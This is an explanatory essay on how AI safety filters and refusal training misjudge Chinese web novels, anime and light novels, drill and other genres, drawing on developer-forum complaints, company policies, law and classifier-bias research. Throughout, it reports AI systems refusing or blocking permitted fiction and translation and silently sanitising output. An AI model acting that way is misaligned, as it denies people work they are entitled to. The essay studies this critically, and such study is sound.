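# How AI content policies misjudge unfamiliar genres and non-Western creative traditions

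## What is a misfiring content policy, and which genres are concerned?

A content policy is a set of written rules about what an online platform or an AI system may show, produce or help with. Companies largely automate enforcement because no staff could read everything users post or request. They run safety classifiers, which are models that label text or images as allowed or harmful, and train chatbots to decline certain requests. Both methods sometimes misfire, meaning that they restrict a work that the policy, properly read, allows.

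Many writers, translators and artists suspect that content policies misfire more often on genres and cultures that the makers of AI systems know less well, such as Chinese web novels, Japanese animation, drill music or Indigenous art. For fiction, nobody appears to have compared refusal rates for web novels or anime with rates for matched Western genres. There are many complaints, but the available evidence comes from related areas.

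A complaint on Google's developer forum was titled *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*. A user was translating *Versatile Mage*, a Chinese fantasy novel, into Ukrainian through the Gemini API, which lets outside programs send requests to Google's Gemini models. The API returned a "Prohibited Content" error twenty times in a row. In the chapter, a fire spirit evolves and gains the power to shift between a childlike body, described with the words "loli" and "porcelain doll", and the body of a grown woman, an "enticing belle". The user thinks a filter found "loli", "infant stage" and "enticing" in one prompt and treated the passage as sexual material about a child, although it had no sexual content.

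That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it, because the user described the passage without posting it and the thread contains no explanation from Google. Google Cloud's documentation page *Safety and content filters* says the error code flags prohibited contents, "usually CSAM" (child sexual abuse material), so the user's guess about the category is plausible. The guess that simple keyword matching caused the block is shakier, because Google's *Safety settings* lists a separate error code for blocklists, which are lists of words whose presence alone triggers a block. A model that scores the whole passage could also block it if those few words weigh heavily in its score.

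There is also a reasonable case for stopping at such wording. "Loli" derives from *Lolita*. Fans use it loosely for any small, young-looking girl character, but it is also a label for sexualised drawings and stories about such characters. Anyone who wants that material can say that the character is a spirit, a thousand years old, or an adult in some scenes. If the chapter presents the child form itself as alluring, the magical explanation doesn't excuse it, and some countries' laws cover fictional minors as well as real ones. The *Versatile Mage* block is a plausible misfire, but the user left out the sentences that would settle the matter.

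Other reports on the same forum need similar care. In *False Positive*, a developer building a story generator around the game *Goddess of Victory: NIKKE* reported that most prompts containing the name of one character, Rapi, triggered the prohibited-content error. The sample prompt named four characters and a place, and in its plot they meet two others. The developer suspected that the name resembled some unsafe word. This example is strong because anyone can read the prompt. A weaker example is pfc's report, in *Increasing 'PROHIBITED_CONTENT' Errors with gemini-2.5-pro Model*, of a block on "Slm", a Turkish abbreviation for "hello". Someone else then sent the same word and got a normal reply.

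### Where a request can stop

The first filtering happens before anyone uses the model, when developers choose its training text. They commonly remove some material, such as pages with a great deal of sexual language. This filtering produces no error message. Its effect appears later, if at all, when the model handles a genre badly because it was trained on few examples of it.

When the user sends a chapter, a classifier can examine the prompt before the model responds. The fire spirit chapter appears to have been blocked at this stage, since the user mentions blocked prompts. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide from Google's platform for app developers, describes two layers. Built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons apply to every prompt and response, and developers cannot switch them off. A second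 layer covers harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and developers can adjust it. Google leaves this second layer off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models, and suggests that someone writing video game dialogue might reasonably allow more content rated "dangerous". Google therefore allows for genre, but only in the adjustable layer. The translator asked for a way to bypass the filter for fiction, but no such setting exists for this error code.

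A prompt that passes the input classifier reaches the model, which may still decline it. Developers train models to do this through refusal training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safety staff work with its training teams on which behaviours its model, Claude, should and should not exhibit, including declining to help with harmful illegal activities. When a model declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. The fire-spirit translator reported switching to Claude and finding that it did the work without such blocks. This suggests that the two companies' systems treat this kind of material differently, but it doesn't show which system handled the chapter correctly.

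The next layer is a classifier that checks the output. When a Google filter blocks a response, according to Google Cloud, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback. A second person in the same thread, writing in Chinese, described how this affects a translator of Japanese novels. The scenes that triggered the filter were suitable for all ages: a child too nervous to sleep in a new home, two children huddled under one blanket, someone getting a wet mouth from eating a peach. At first, the filter cut the translation off partway, and asking Gemini to continue would recover the rest. Later, it returned nothing, so there was no longer any hint of which sentence had triggered the block.

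Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation. Depending on their results, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether.

The last place is the platform where the translator publishes the finished chapter. A fiction site, video service or social network has its own content policy and classifiers, and usually human moderators and a button for user reports. It can remove text that an AI company's filters let through, even long after publication, and the author then loses readers and sometimes income.

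### What the user gets back

These stages produce different outcomes, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others. A block returns an error and no text. In a refusal, the model replies but declines, perhaps with a reason, so the user can at least rephrase or argue. A warning lets the work proceed but attaches a notice to it or to the user's account. Anthropic lists account warnings among its measures, with termination for severe cases.

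The fourth outcome is sanitising, where the system does the task but softens or leaves out explicit details without saying so. In translation this is arguably worse than a block, because the reader of the Ukrainian version cannot tell that anything is missing. A researcher who counts only error messages will miss it too. *LLMs for Translation* (2025), a paper on how Gemini translates historical material and how its safety mechanisms affect the result, argues that accuracy matters even more when a text describes difficult human experience. Its test material is historical partly because turning living people's testimony into test sets would raise privacy and consent problems.

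A false positive is a harmless item that a system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags. A false negative is a harmful item that the system lets through. Classifiers usually give a score instead of a yes or no, and the threshold is the score above which the system blocks an item. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones.

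A Google Cloud code sample instructs Gemini to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The sample sets every adjustable filter to its strictest threshold. The harassment filter gives the reply a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31, both of which count as medium, and blocks it. This looks like a false positive, because Google's definition of harassment concerns abusive comments about another individual, and the universe is not an individual. The setting that blocks only high scores would have let the reply through, but it would also have let through a truly abusive message with the same scores.

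The balance is different for child safety, because a company will fear a single false negative far more than annoying many translators with false positives. It therefore accepts some false positives deliberately, and critics can fairly ask whether these affect some genres and traditions more than others.

Complaints are a poor guide to which genres a filter misjudges, partly because works differ in length. Hoesly (2022), in *Chinese Xianxia 仙侠 Web Novels and Community Translation*, notes that web novels can run to hundreds or thousands of chapters and cites one with 12,468. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter wrongly blocks one harmless chapter in every thousand, at random and regardless of genre. The translator of a 40-chapter novel then has about a 4% chance of meeting any block. For a web novel of 1,000 chapters the chance is about 63%, and the translator of the 12,468-chapter book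 should expect about twelve blocks. Web novel translators would therefore have more to complain about even if the filter treated every genre alike.

### The genres and what a stranger may misread

A web novel is fiction published online chapter by chapter. Globalizing Danmei's *What are Chinese Web Novels?*, an introduction on a Grinnell College website, describes a business built on small payments, reader comments and cliffhangers. A passage's meaning may depend on events 400 chapters earlier, which are missing when a filter receives only one chapter. Transmigration plots are also easy to misjudge because the hero wakes up in another person's body. An adult office worker may narrate from a teenager's body, which makes the character's age ambiguous, though regular readers take this for granted.

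Xianxia is a Chinese fantasy genre about people who seek immortality through martial and spiritual training, known as cultivation. *Xiuzhen (Immortality Cultivation) Fantasy* (2020), a study by the religion scholar Zhange Ni, traces the genre's imagery to Daoist alchemy and describes worlds of rigorous self-training, fierce rivalry and combat with monsters. Heroes refine pills from rare herbs and minerals, and they kill rivals casually. Out of context, a scene of pill-making can resemble a drug recipe, and a killing can seem to endorse murder. Human translators also struggle with xianxia, which Hoesly ranks among the hardest web novel genres to translate because fan translators often encounter unfamiliar histories, tropes and culture-specific terms.

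Danmei is a Chinese genre of romance between men, written mostly by and for women. Many danmei stories use xianxia settings, where members of the same school address one another as "senior brother" or "junior brother" without being related. A literal translation of a love scene can therefore look like incest.

Light novels are short Japanese novels, usually illustrated and aimed at teenagers and young adults. Anime is Japanese animation, and manga are Japanese comics. The three overlap heavily. Yuri Kitayama's *Seirei Gensōki*, for example, started on a Japanese fiction website in 2014, came out as light novels from 2015 and reached television as an anime in 2021, according to Bookmate's *Yuri Kitayama*. The same story can therefore be subject to text filters in one form and image filters in another. The drawing style is the convention most open to misreading. It gives adults large eyes,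 small noses and smooth faces, so someone unfamiliar with it, or a classifier trained mostly on photographs, may mistake a grown woman for a girl.

Drill is a style of rap that began in Chicago and developed a distinct British form in London. Its lyrics are full of first-person threats and boasts. Listeners who know the genre often understand these as the words of a persona, but a stranger may mistake them for a confession or a plan.

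None of these genres is obscure. Jinjiang Literature City, a leading site for danmei, had 53.66 million registered users as of April 2022, 91% of them female (Wang, 2022). Hoesly puts Chinese web fiction as a whole at around seven million writers and twenty-five million novels. "Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar to the people who write the rules and label the examples, and thinly represented in the training data. A filter built in Beijing might handle xianxia well and misjudge an Appalachian murder ballad.

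"Non-Western" is an even rougher label. The drill music that British police and platforms argue over is British. Wampum, the shell beadwork of Indigenous peoples in northeastern North America, comes from the same continent as most of the large AI companies. Class, race or age can separate artists from a system's makers as much as geography does.

### How much fiction people ask for

Misfires on fiction matter because many people use chatbots for fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share through two free chatbots running OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. A language model classed 195,271 of the conversations, or 34%, as requests for fiction, broadly defined to include roleplay, fanfiction and erotica. The researchers checked the model's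 classifications against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand.

That share is much too high to apply to the general public. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user cuts the share to 7.1%. The chatbots required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test their limits. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, Kyle Orland's 2025 Ars Technica article about OpenAI's usage study, reports figures of 1.4% for writing fiction and 4.5% for translation of all kinds. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 1.4% is a lot of fiction. The WildChat analysis covers only English, so it doesn't measure how much fiction people request in Chinese or Japanese, the languages in which web novels and light novels have their home audiences.

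The WildChat data also include automatic toxicity labels, which mark a whole conversation if either of two classifiers flags any turn. By this measure, 35% of the fiction conversations are labelled toxic and, by subtraction, about 7% of the rest. Much of that gap is probably correct labelling, since 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit and the sorting model missed some explicit conversations. Still, fiction conversations are flagged about five times as often as the others, across genres.

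## Which refusals of fiction are intended by law or company rules?

Claude should treat an explicit love scene in a danmei novel exactly as it treats one in an English romance, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits depicting sexual intercourse or sex acts, with no exception for fiction. If a translator submits such a scene and Claude refuses it, Anthropic intended that refusal. Some of the refusals that writers complain about are of this kind and should not be counted as mistakes.

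### What the AI companies forbid

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, summarises three tiers of content. The first contains only sexual content involving minors, which the model must not produce or transform, even by translating a text the user supplies. The second covers dangerous information and sensitive personal data. The third, "sensitive" tier includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts and may transform when a user supplies them.

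OpenAI's rules allow a model to translate an explicit scene between adults, but Anthropic's policy has no such allowance. Refusing to translate a chapter with such a scene would therefore be a mistake under OpenAI's rules but correct enforcement of Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's position on new erotica is less clear. Eight months after the February 2025 edition, Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* reported that the company planned to loosen its restrictions. But by September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" several times and had no launch date for it. The first commitment in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* is to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI has been working on systems that estimate a user's age, and an adult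 mistaken for a teenager could get a refusal unrelated to genre.

OpenAI says the Model Spec is meant partly to help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. It can do this only in part. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, and the document covers the models but not the monitoring and enforcement around them. Someone whose prompt was blocked by a separate filter can't tell from the Spec whether the block was intended.

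Anthropic's second document, *Claude's Constitution*, guides the training of the model itself. In it, Askell and Carlsmith treat dark themes in fiction as a matter of judgment. They accept that creative work can explore sexual abuse, crime or torture, and want Claude to weigh the work's value against the chance that someone is using it as a shield. The faults they list include refusing to engage with clearly fictional material, judging a request harmful by its "superficial features", and giving a watered-down, sanitised version without telling the user why. By contrast, generating child sexual abuse material is one of seven prohibitions that no argument or instruction can lift.

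The usage policy bars users from promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence or gore. This rule is much harder to apply than the ban on sex acts, because two readers can apply it to the same passage and reach different conclusions. A reader new to xianxia might think its casual killings trivialise slaughter, while one who knows the genre's conventions would probably see an ordinary fight scene.

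Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, and content that facilitates violence. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, so a novelist could argue for an exception on artistic grounds.

No company explains in these rules whose conventions count when a model judges context. One fiction platform, AI Dungeon, does make an exception for genre. Its *Community Guidelines*, which govern what players of the text adventure game may publish, forbid discriminatory content but exempt fantasy versions, giving the example of dwarves loathing elves. The exemption is sensible and would presumably cover feuding xianxia sects too. But the example comes from the kind of fantasy the platform's audience knows best, and a moderator who had never read xianxia would have to work out the parallel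 alone.

Platforms that host finished works have similar gaps. YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* covers illustrated and animated material as well as real footage. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy makes allowances for "real world art" and lists photographs of paintings and sculptures as examples. A manga page drawn on a tablet has no physical original to photograph, so it fits those examples less well than a museum nude. If a moderator removed it for that reason, the rule would be at fault.

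An absolute ban can also be misapplied. The rule "Never sexualise a minor" makes no exception for artistic value, but a person or classifier must still decide whether the character is a minor and whether the scene is sexual. Both questions are open in the fire-spirit chapter.

### Drawn and written minors in three legal systems

Photographs of real children being abused are illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but the three countries' laws differ on depictions of fictional children.

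In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appear to show minors, partly because making them does not involve abusing a child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings of minors in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minors are real. Its main provision applies only if the image is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

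Christopher Handley, a manga collector in Iowa, pleaded guilty in 2009 under the 2003 law over comics he had ordered from Japan, and a judge sentenced him to six months in prison. Written stories can be obscene as well. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld most of a Texas man's convictions over a website that published stories about the sexual abuse of children.

American limits on possessing obscene images have both loosened and tightened since 2025. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors at home, relying on an older Supreme Court decision that protects private possession of obscene material. The judge let the charges for producing and distributing such images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. In September 2025, a Texas law took effect that makes it a crime to possess obscene images that appear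 to show someone under 18, including cartoons and animation.

The United Kingdom is stricter about drawings. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, possession alone can bring up to three years in prison in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on a child's genital or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. It can count as an image of a child if that is the predominant impression, even when some physical features are adult, so the claim that a character is a thousand years old would be a poor defence. Prose falls under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which allows a defence of literary merit. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill with a new offence covering AI tools designed to make child abuse images, but the bill did not change the test for drawings.

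When Japan extended its 1999 child pornography law to simple possession in 2014, legislators left out manga, anime and computer graphics that do not depict real children, after artists and publishers had campaigned against including them. The penal code still bans distributing obscene material of any kind, including drawings, which is why Japanese publishers obscure genitals, and local ordinances restrict what shops may sell to minors. Even so, shops in Tokyo can lawfully sell some comics that people could be prosecuted for owning in London.

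### Why companies go beyond the law

An AI company that followed each country's law exactly would need to know where every user was, keep several versions of its rules, and apply the American obscenity test, which depends on community standards and artistic value, within a fraction of a second. Users could also generate something where it was legal and send it where it was not. One strict rule is cheaper and safer. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction" and bars users from sexualising minors in fictional settings and in roleplay with the model. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* requires developers to use the same age limit. Both companies also consider harm to themselves. OpenAI (2025) lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith include harms to Anthropic among those that Claude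 should consider.

AI companies adopt the strictest country's rule where the harm is grave, major markets roughly agree, and few people will publicly defend the other side. Sexual material about children meets all three conditions. Companies do not do this for every subject. They do not apply China's restrictions on gay romance to readers in Canada, and Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to pick out material for a government to censor.

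The child-protection case for refusing some fiction starts with how offenders use it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* reports that some users upload real abuse images as part of a fictional sexual roleplay, and that others try to coax the model into writing stories that put minors in sexual situations. From text alone, a company cannot tell an invented child from a neighbour's child whose name the writer has changed. Any exception for art would be public, so people who want the material would learn to claim it.

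The harm can extend beyond the user. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from a US nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, warns that misuse of AI affects victim identification as well as the spread of abuse. Synthetic images can slow investigators trying to identify which pictures show a real child in danger. Campaigners add that offenders show sexualised drawings to children to make abuse seem normal, and that a steady supply of such material may increase some people's interest rather than satisfy it. The evidence for this last claim is disputed, but the other claims do not depend on it.

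Companies use several defences based on this reasoning. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes filtering abuse material out of training data and running classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, the company trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise minors and reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Meta removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing underage or non-consensual content, knowing that this also removes some pictures of consenting adults.

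Askell and Carlsmith argue in general terms that firm lines make the most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would reward manipulation. They accept that treating such a line as uncrossable will sometimes be a mistake.

Artists and publishers object that this reasoning has no clear limit. A drawing has no victim in the way a photograph does, and in *Ashcroft* the Supreme Court cited *Romeo and Juliet* to show how long writers have treated teenage sexuality as a subject. Survivors write about their own abuse, and a rule that bans the subject silences them as well as their abusers. Manga artists have a more practical worry, since nobody can prove the age of a stylised figure. A publisher who cannot predict how old a character will look to others may drop lawful work to be safe. Some also argue that police and companies should focus on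 protecting real children.

These objections are strongest when a work portrays abuse as abuse, or lets two sixteen-year-olds fall in love without eroticising them, and very weak when the story is a pretext for sexual content. Anthropic's policy does not define "sexualise", the word on which the hardest decisions depend. OpenAI's *Usage policies* has a similar problem. Its November 2025 text forbids "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" in a list of harms to minors. If "underaged" describes the characters, the phrase could cover any game in which a teenage hero fights monsters, a common plot in light novels and Western young-adult fiction. OpenAI is very unlikely to intend that, but a cautious classifier might learn to block such games.

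### Pressure from payment companies and app stores

Some restrictions start with financial firms that never look at the work. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It then removed a large number of adult games, many with incest themes. About a week later itch.io, a smaller shop for independent games, comics and books, hid all works marked as adult from its search and browsing pages.

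Both moves followed a campaign by Collective Shout, an Australian group, urging payment companies to stop processing sales on the two sites because they carried games about rape and incest. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve said payment processors had rejected its policy of selling anything legal and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or could damage the brand. Both accounts can be true, because a card network writes a broad rule, a bank reads it cautiously, and the shop, which would lose its income if it guessed wrong, is even more cautious. None of them has to decide whether a particular work is harmful, and the artist has nobody to appeal to.

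Valve and itch.io imposed these restrictions deliberately, but the restrictions also affected many works they hadn't meant to target. Because itch.io chose what to hide by the adult label, it hid a comic about recovering from abuse along with the games that had prompted the campaign. The site began restoring free adult works at the end of that month and kept paid ones hidden for longer while it looked for payment processors willing to handle them.

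Japanese sellers had faced the same pressure earlier. In 2024 DLsite, a large shop for independent manga and games, first renamed some of its tags for sexual themes and then stopped taking Visa and Mastercard. The works were legal to sell in Japan. An international card network can therefore bring foreign standards into a country whose legislators chose different ones.

App stores have comparable power. Apple bans overtly sexual or pornographic apps. In November 2018 it removed the blogging service Tumblr from its store after child abuse images turned up there, and within weeks Tumblr announced a ban on most adult content, including drawings of sex acts. Advertising networks have similar power. Google's *Sexually explicit content* rule, for sites that earn money from its advertisements, disallows "cartoon porn or hentai" (sexually explicit anime and manga) and "lolita or teen-themed pornography".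 The same rule covers graphic sexual text, video and games from anywhere, so naming a Japanese genre is not in itself unfair. But a web novel site that depends on advertising has good reason to avoid even permitted material that comes close to breaking the rule.

A company that builds a writing app on another company's AI may also have to follow that supplier's rules. Scene One, a small company that makes software for novelists, allows nearly all kinds of stories, but its AI supplier limits sexual and violent content and could cut off its access. In its *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant*, Scene One warns customers that the supplier's definition of this content is hard to pin down and changes from time to time. A romance writer using the app may therefore be refused under rules that neither she nor Scene One can fully see.

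### Stricter rules at home

China censors web fiction more harshly than Western companies do. Its criminal law punishes making or spreading obscene material for profit, with sentences of up to life imprisonment in the gravest cases. The law exempts works of artistic value that contain erotic passages, but this has given danmei authors little protection. Rules from 1988 on obscene publications specifically list lewd, detailed descriptions of gay sex.

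In 2018 a court in Anhui province sentenced a danmei author who wrote as Tianyi to ten and a half years in prison. She had sold about 7,000 copies of an explicit novel and earned roughly 150,000 yuan, just over 20,000 US dollars. The sentence provoked an outcry in China, where people compared it with lighter sentences for rape. A wider crackdown began in 2024, when police in Anhui pursued authors who published on Haitang, a site based in Taiwan. One of the best-known, who wrote as Yunjian, received four and a half years. In 2025 police in Lanzhou summoned more Haitang authors, many of them young women who had earned very little from their writing. Some lived far from Lanzhou, and critics accused the police of crossing provincial borders to collect fines.

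Platforms restrict authors long before the police do. The danmei site Jinjiang bars authors from describing anything sexual below the neck, and it renamed its danmei category "pure love". In 2021 China's broadcasting regulator told producers to stop adapting danmei for television. Writers respond by using ellipses, fades to black and code words, or by moving the explicit chapters abroad.

These facts suggest that ignorance of a genre does not explain every restriction. Jinjiang's moderators know danmei about as well as anyone, and they remove love scenes because they recognise them. Familiarity with a genre may reduce misreadings, but it does not loosen the rules. A Chinese chatbot that declines a kiss scene between two men is therefore probably enforcing local policy, whereas an American one that takes "senior brother" as a sign of incest has misread the text. Comparisons of refusal rates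 across countries would have to separate policy enforcement from misreading.

### One rule for the whole world

People who enforce content policies for a living share some of the artists' doubts about universal rules. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 of them, ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents and including some who worked in civil society. They agreed that good moderation should be, among other things, consistent and sensitive to context, and that technology companies fail at this. Blackwell concludes that seeking rules that work everywhere produces vague, Western-centric policies, and that crude automated enforcement makes matters worse for people outside the dominant culture.

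A universal rule can become vague because its writers leave out details that vary from place to place and fall back on words such as "glorify" or "trivialise". Someone else must then interpret those words. Blackwell describes outsourced moderators who review hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and someone working that fast will tend to rely on whatever seems normal to them. The participants based their verdict on experience with social media. It does not include a count of wrongful removals or show that AI systems treat novels the same way.

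Blackwell also places much of the blame on business incentives, such as chronic underinvestment in safety and a preference for growth. If that is right, better wording would achieve little unless companies also paid people who know the material. Even then, some rules would stay as they are. Anthropic, for example, chose a precise age limit knowing that national laws differ. Local knowledge would not change that limit, but it can help establish how old a character is and whether the scene is sexual at all.

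## Why would a safety system err more often on a genre it knows less well?

A classifier can flag one genre too often even if no rule mentions it and nobody who built the classifier dislikes the genre. This can happen in at least five ways, and several can affect the same chapter.

### Single words

In a xianxia chapter, an elder might swallow a poison pill and a rival sect might massacre his clan. The words "poison", "pill" and "massacre" also appear in requests for help with real killings. Most classifiers now learn from labelled examples, rather than a word list, which features of a text predict the label "harmful", and a single word is often a good enough predictor. If "poison" predicts the label correctly nearly every time in training, learning to distinguish a poisoning in a story from a request for a poison recipe would barely improve the classifier's accuracy on those examples.

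In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that eight small, freely downloadable language models had refused, and replaced one ordinary word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they had identified as unimportant changed refusals by 2 points at most. In a separate test on one model, they added a stray word with strong sexual or violent associations to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points. The prompts were short, and one word probably has less effect in a chapter of several thousand, but a xianxia chapter usually has more than one such word.

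Guardrails, the classifiers that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, can also flag harmless text because of particular words. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a guardrail's false positives came mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guardrails, found that three guardrails' verdicts correlated with those of a word blocklist.

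Classifiers that react to single words misjudge familiar genres too. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe preparing old books and newspapers as training text. They tried an existing toxicity classifier trained on modern web pages, but it overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army", which are likely to appear in a war novel from any country. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" appeared often and always meant a female dog or other animal. Reliance on single words therefore doesn't by itself explain why a classifier would err more often on an unfamiliar genre.

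### Too few harmless examples

A classifier loses a bad association if its training data include enough harmless texts with the same word. English swearing shows this well. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss a 2021 test of four hate speech detectors, which handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. When speakers used a slur that their own group had reclaimed, the detectors were right only about 18% to 40% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues' explanation is that harmless swearing is common in training data and friendly uses of slurs are rare. (All three work for or advise a company that develops an alternative to word-based detection, so they have an interest in this argument.)

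The same could happen with xianxia threats. Angry characters vow to exterminate an enemy's "nine generations", a stock phrase that comes from a punishment in imperial China. If "exterminate" and "generations" appeared together in a classifier's training data mainly in extremist posts, the classifier will rate the phrase as likely to be harmful.

Refusal training can create similar associations. Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model may learn to refuse the harmless parts of those requests as well. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the harmful element from training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about how to open a filing cabinet legally. A small model refused about 4% of these harmless versions before refusal training and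 all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When the researchers added ordinary harmless requests to the training, the model still refused 71%.

They then compared two sets of harmless examples. One held about 22,000 general requests, and the other held only 248 that reused the innocent wording of the harmful ones. With the large set, one model refused 96% of a collection of school maths problems. With the small set, it refused 1%, but the share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from about 1% to 8%. No commercial chatbot refuses 96% of maths problems, so the effects won't be as large in practice, but they probably run in the same direction. A developer who wants fewer mistakes on xianxia would need harmless scenes of poisonings and clan feuds, and adding more general requests would hardly help.

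Developers add harmless examples to training data when they think of them. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) reduced false positives by training a guardrail on harmless sentences with words such as "kill", as when a programmer kills a frozen process. An engineer is much more likely to think of that example than of a cultivator "slaying the three corpses", a Daoist expression for ridding the body of harmful spirits.

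For danmei, the shortage of examples may start earlier, in the model's training text. Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that when developers block pornographic sites from that text, they also lose text connected with gay and transgender people. That leaves fewer harmless examples of men in love, and if the remaining examples are often abusive, the word "gay" itself can become a warning sign.

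### Annotators who apply their own norms

People label many of the training examples, and they are often paid workers who see a short text without knowing who wrote it. If they misjudge a community's way of speaking, the classifier learns the mistake as the correct answer.

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. It marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white Americans. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy was higher for the African American tweets (94%, compared with 88%), presumably because the workers had labelled most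 of those tweets offensive and the classifier agreed. The 46% figure doesn't apply to everyday tweets, since the dataset's creators had searched for terms from a hate speech database and so collected unusually rough language.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether background information changed how annotators judged the same tweets. Without any, annotators answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone. That fell to 33% when the researchers identified the dialect, and to 30% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The researchers acknowledge that some annotators may have just wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

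Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American texts and often favoured mainstream English, so the bias can affect a chatbot's own writing as well as the filters around it.

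Annotators' nationality also affects what they label as hateful. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset for which people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa labeled the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Five people per country judged each post, and the majority view became that country's label. All five labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Singapore and South Africa differed on 26%, the most of any pair. Labels matched less often between countries than between randomly mixed groups of annotators, so individual taste alone doesn't explain the differences. Outsiders sometimes missed hatred that locals saw. For example, the Australian majority labeled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians hateful, but the American and Singaporean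 majorities did not.

Annotators can misjudge fiction in a similar way. In Hayao Miyazaki's film *My Neighbor Totoro*, a father shares a bath with his two young daughters, which is an ordinary family habit in Japan. An annotator from a country where this is unusual might label a similar scene in a light novel as suspicious, and classifiers trained on that label would learn the same error.

More recent studies support the idea but suggest a smaller effect. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found only eight safety datasets that recorded both where annotators came from and basic facts such as age and gender. In six, an annotator's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values) helped predict the ratings even after the analysis accounted for those basic facts. In CREHate, adding the zones did not significantly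 improve the predictions. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts. The raters' personal traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained about 27%. People disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm, and I expect many violent fight scenes to fall in that range.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that without enough cultural variety, a dataset's annotators would label roughly 10% of its items safe even though people from some cultures consider them unsafe. These errors are missed harms, so hiring annotators from more countries could lead a company to block more, at least on some subjects.

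### Meaning lost in translation and in short excerpts

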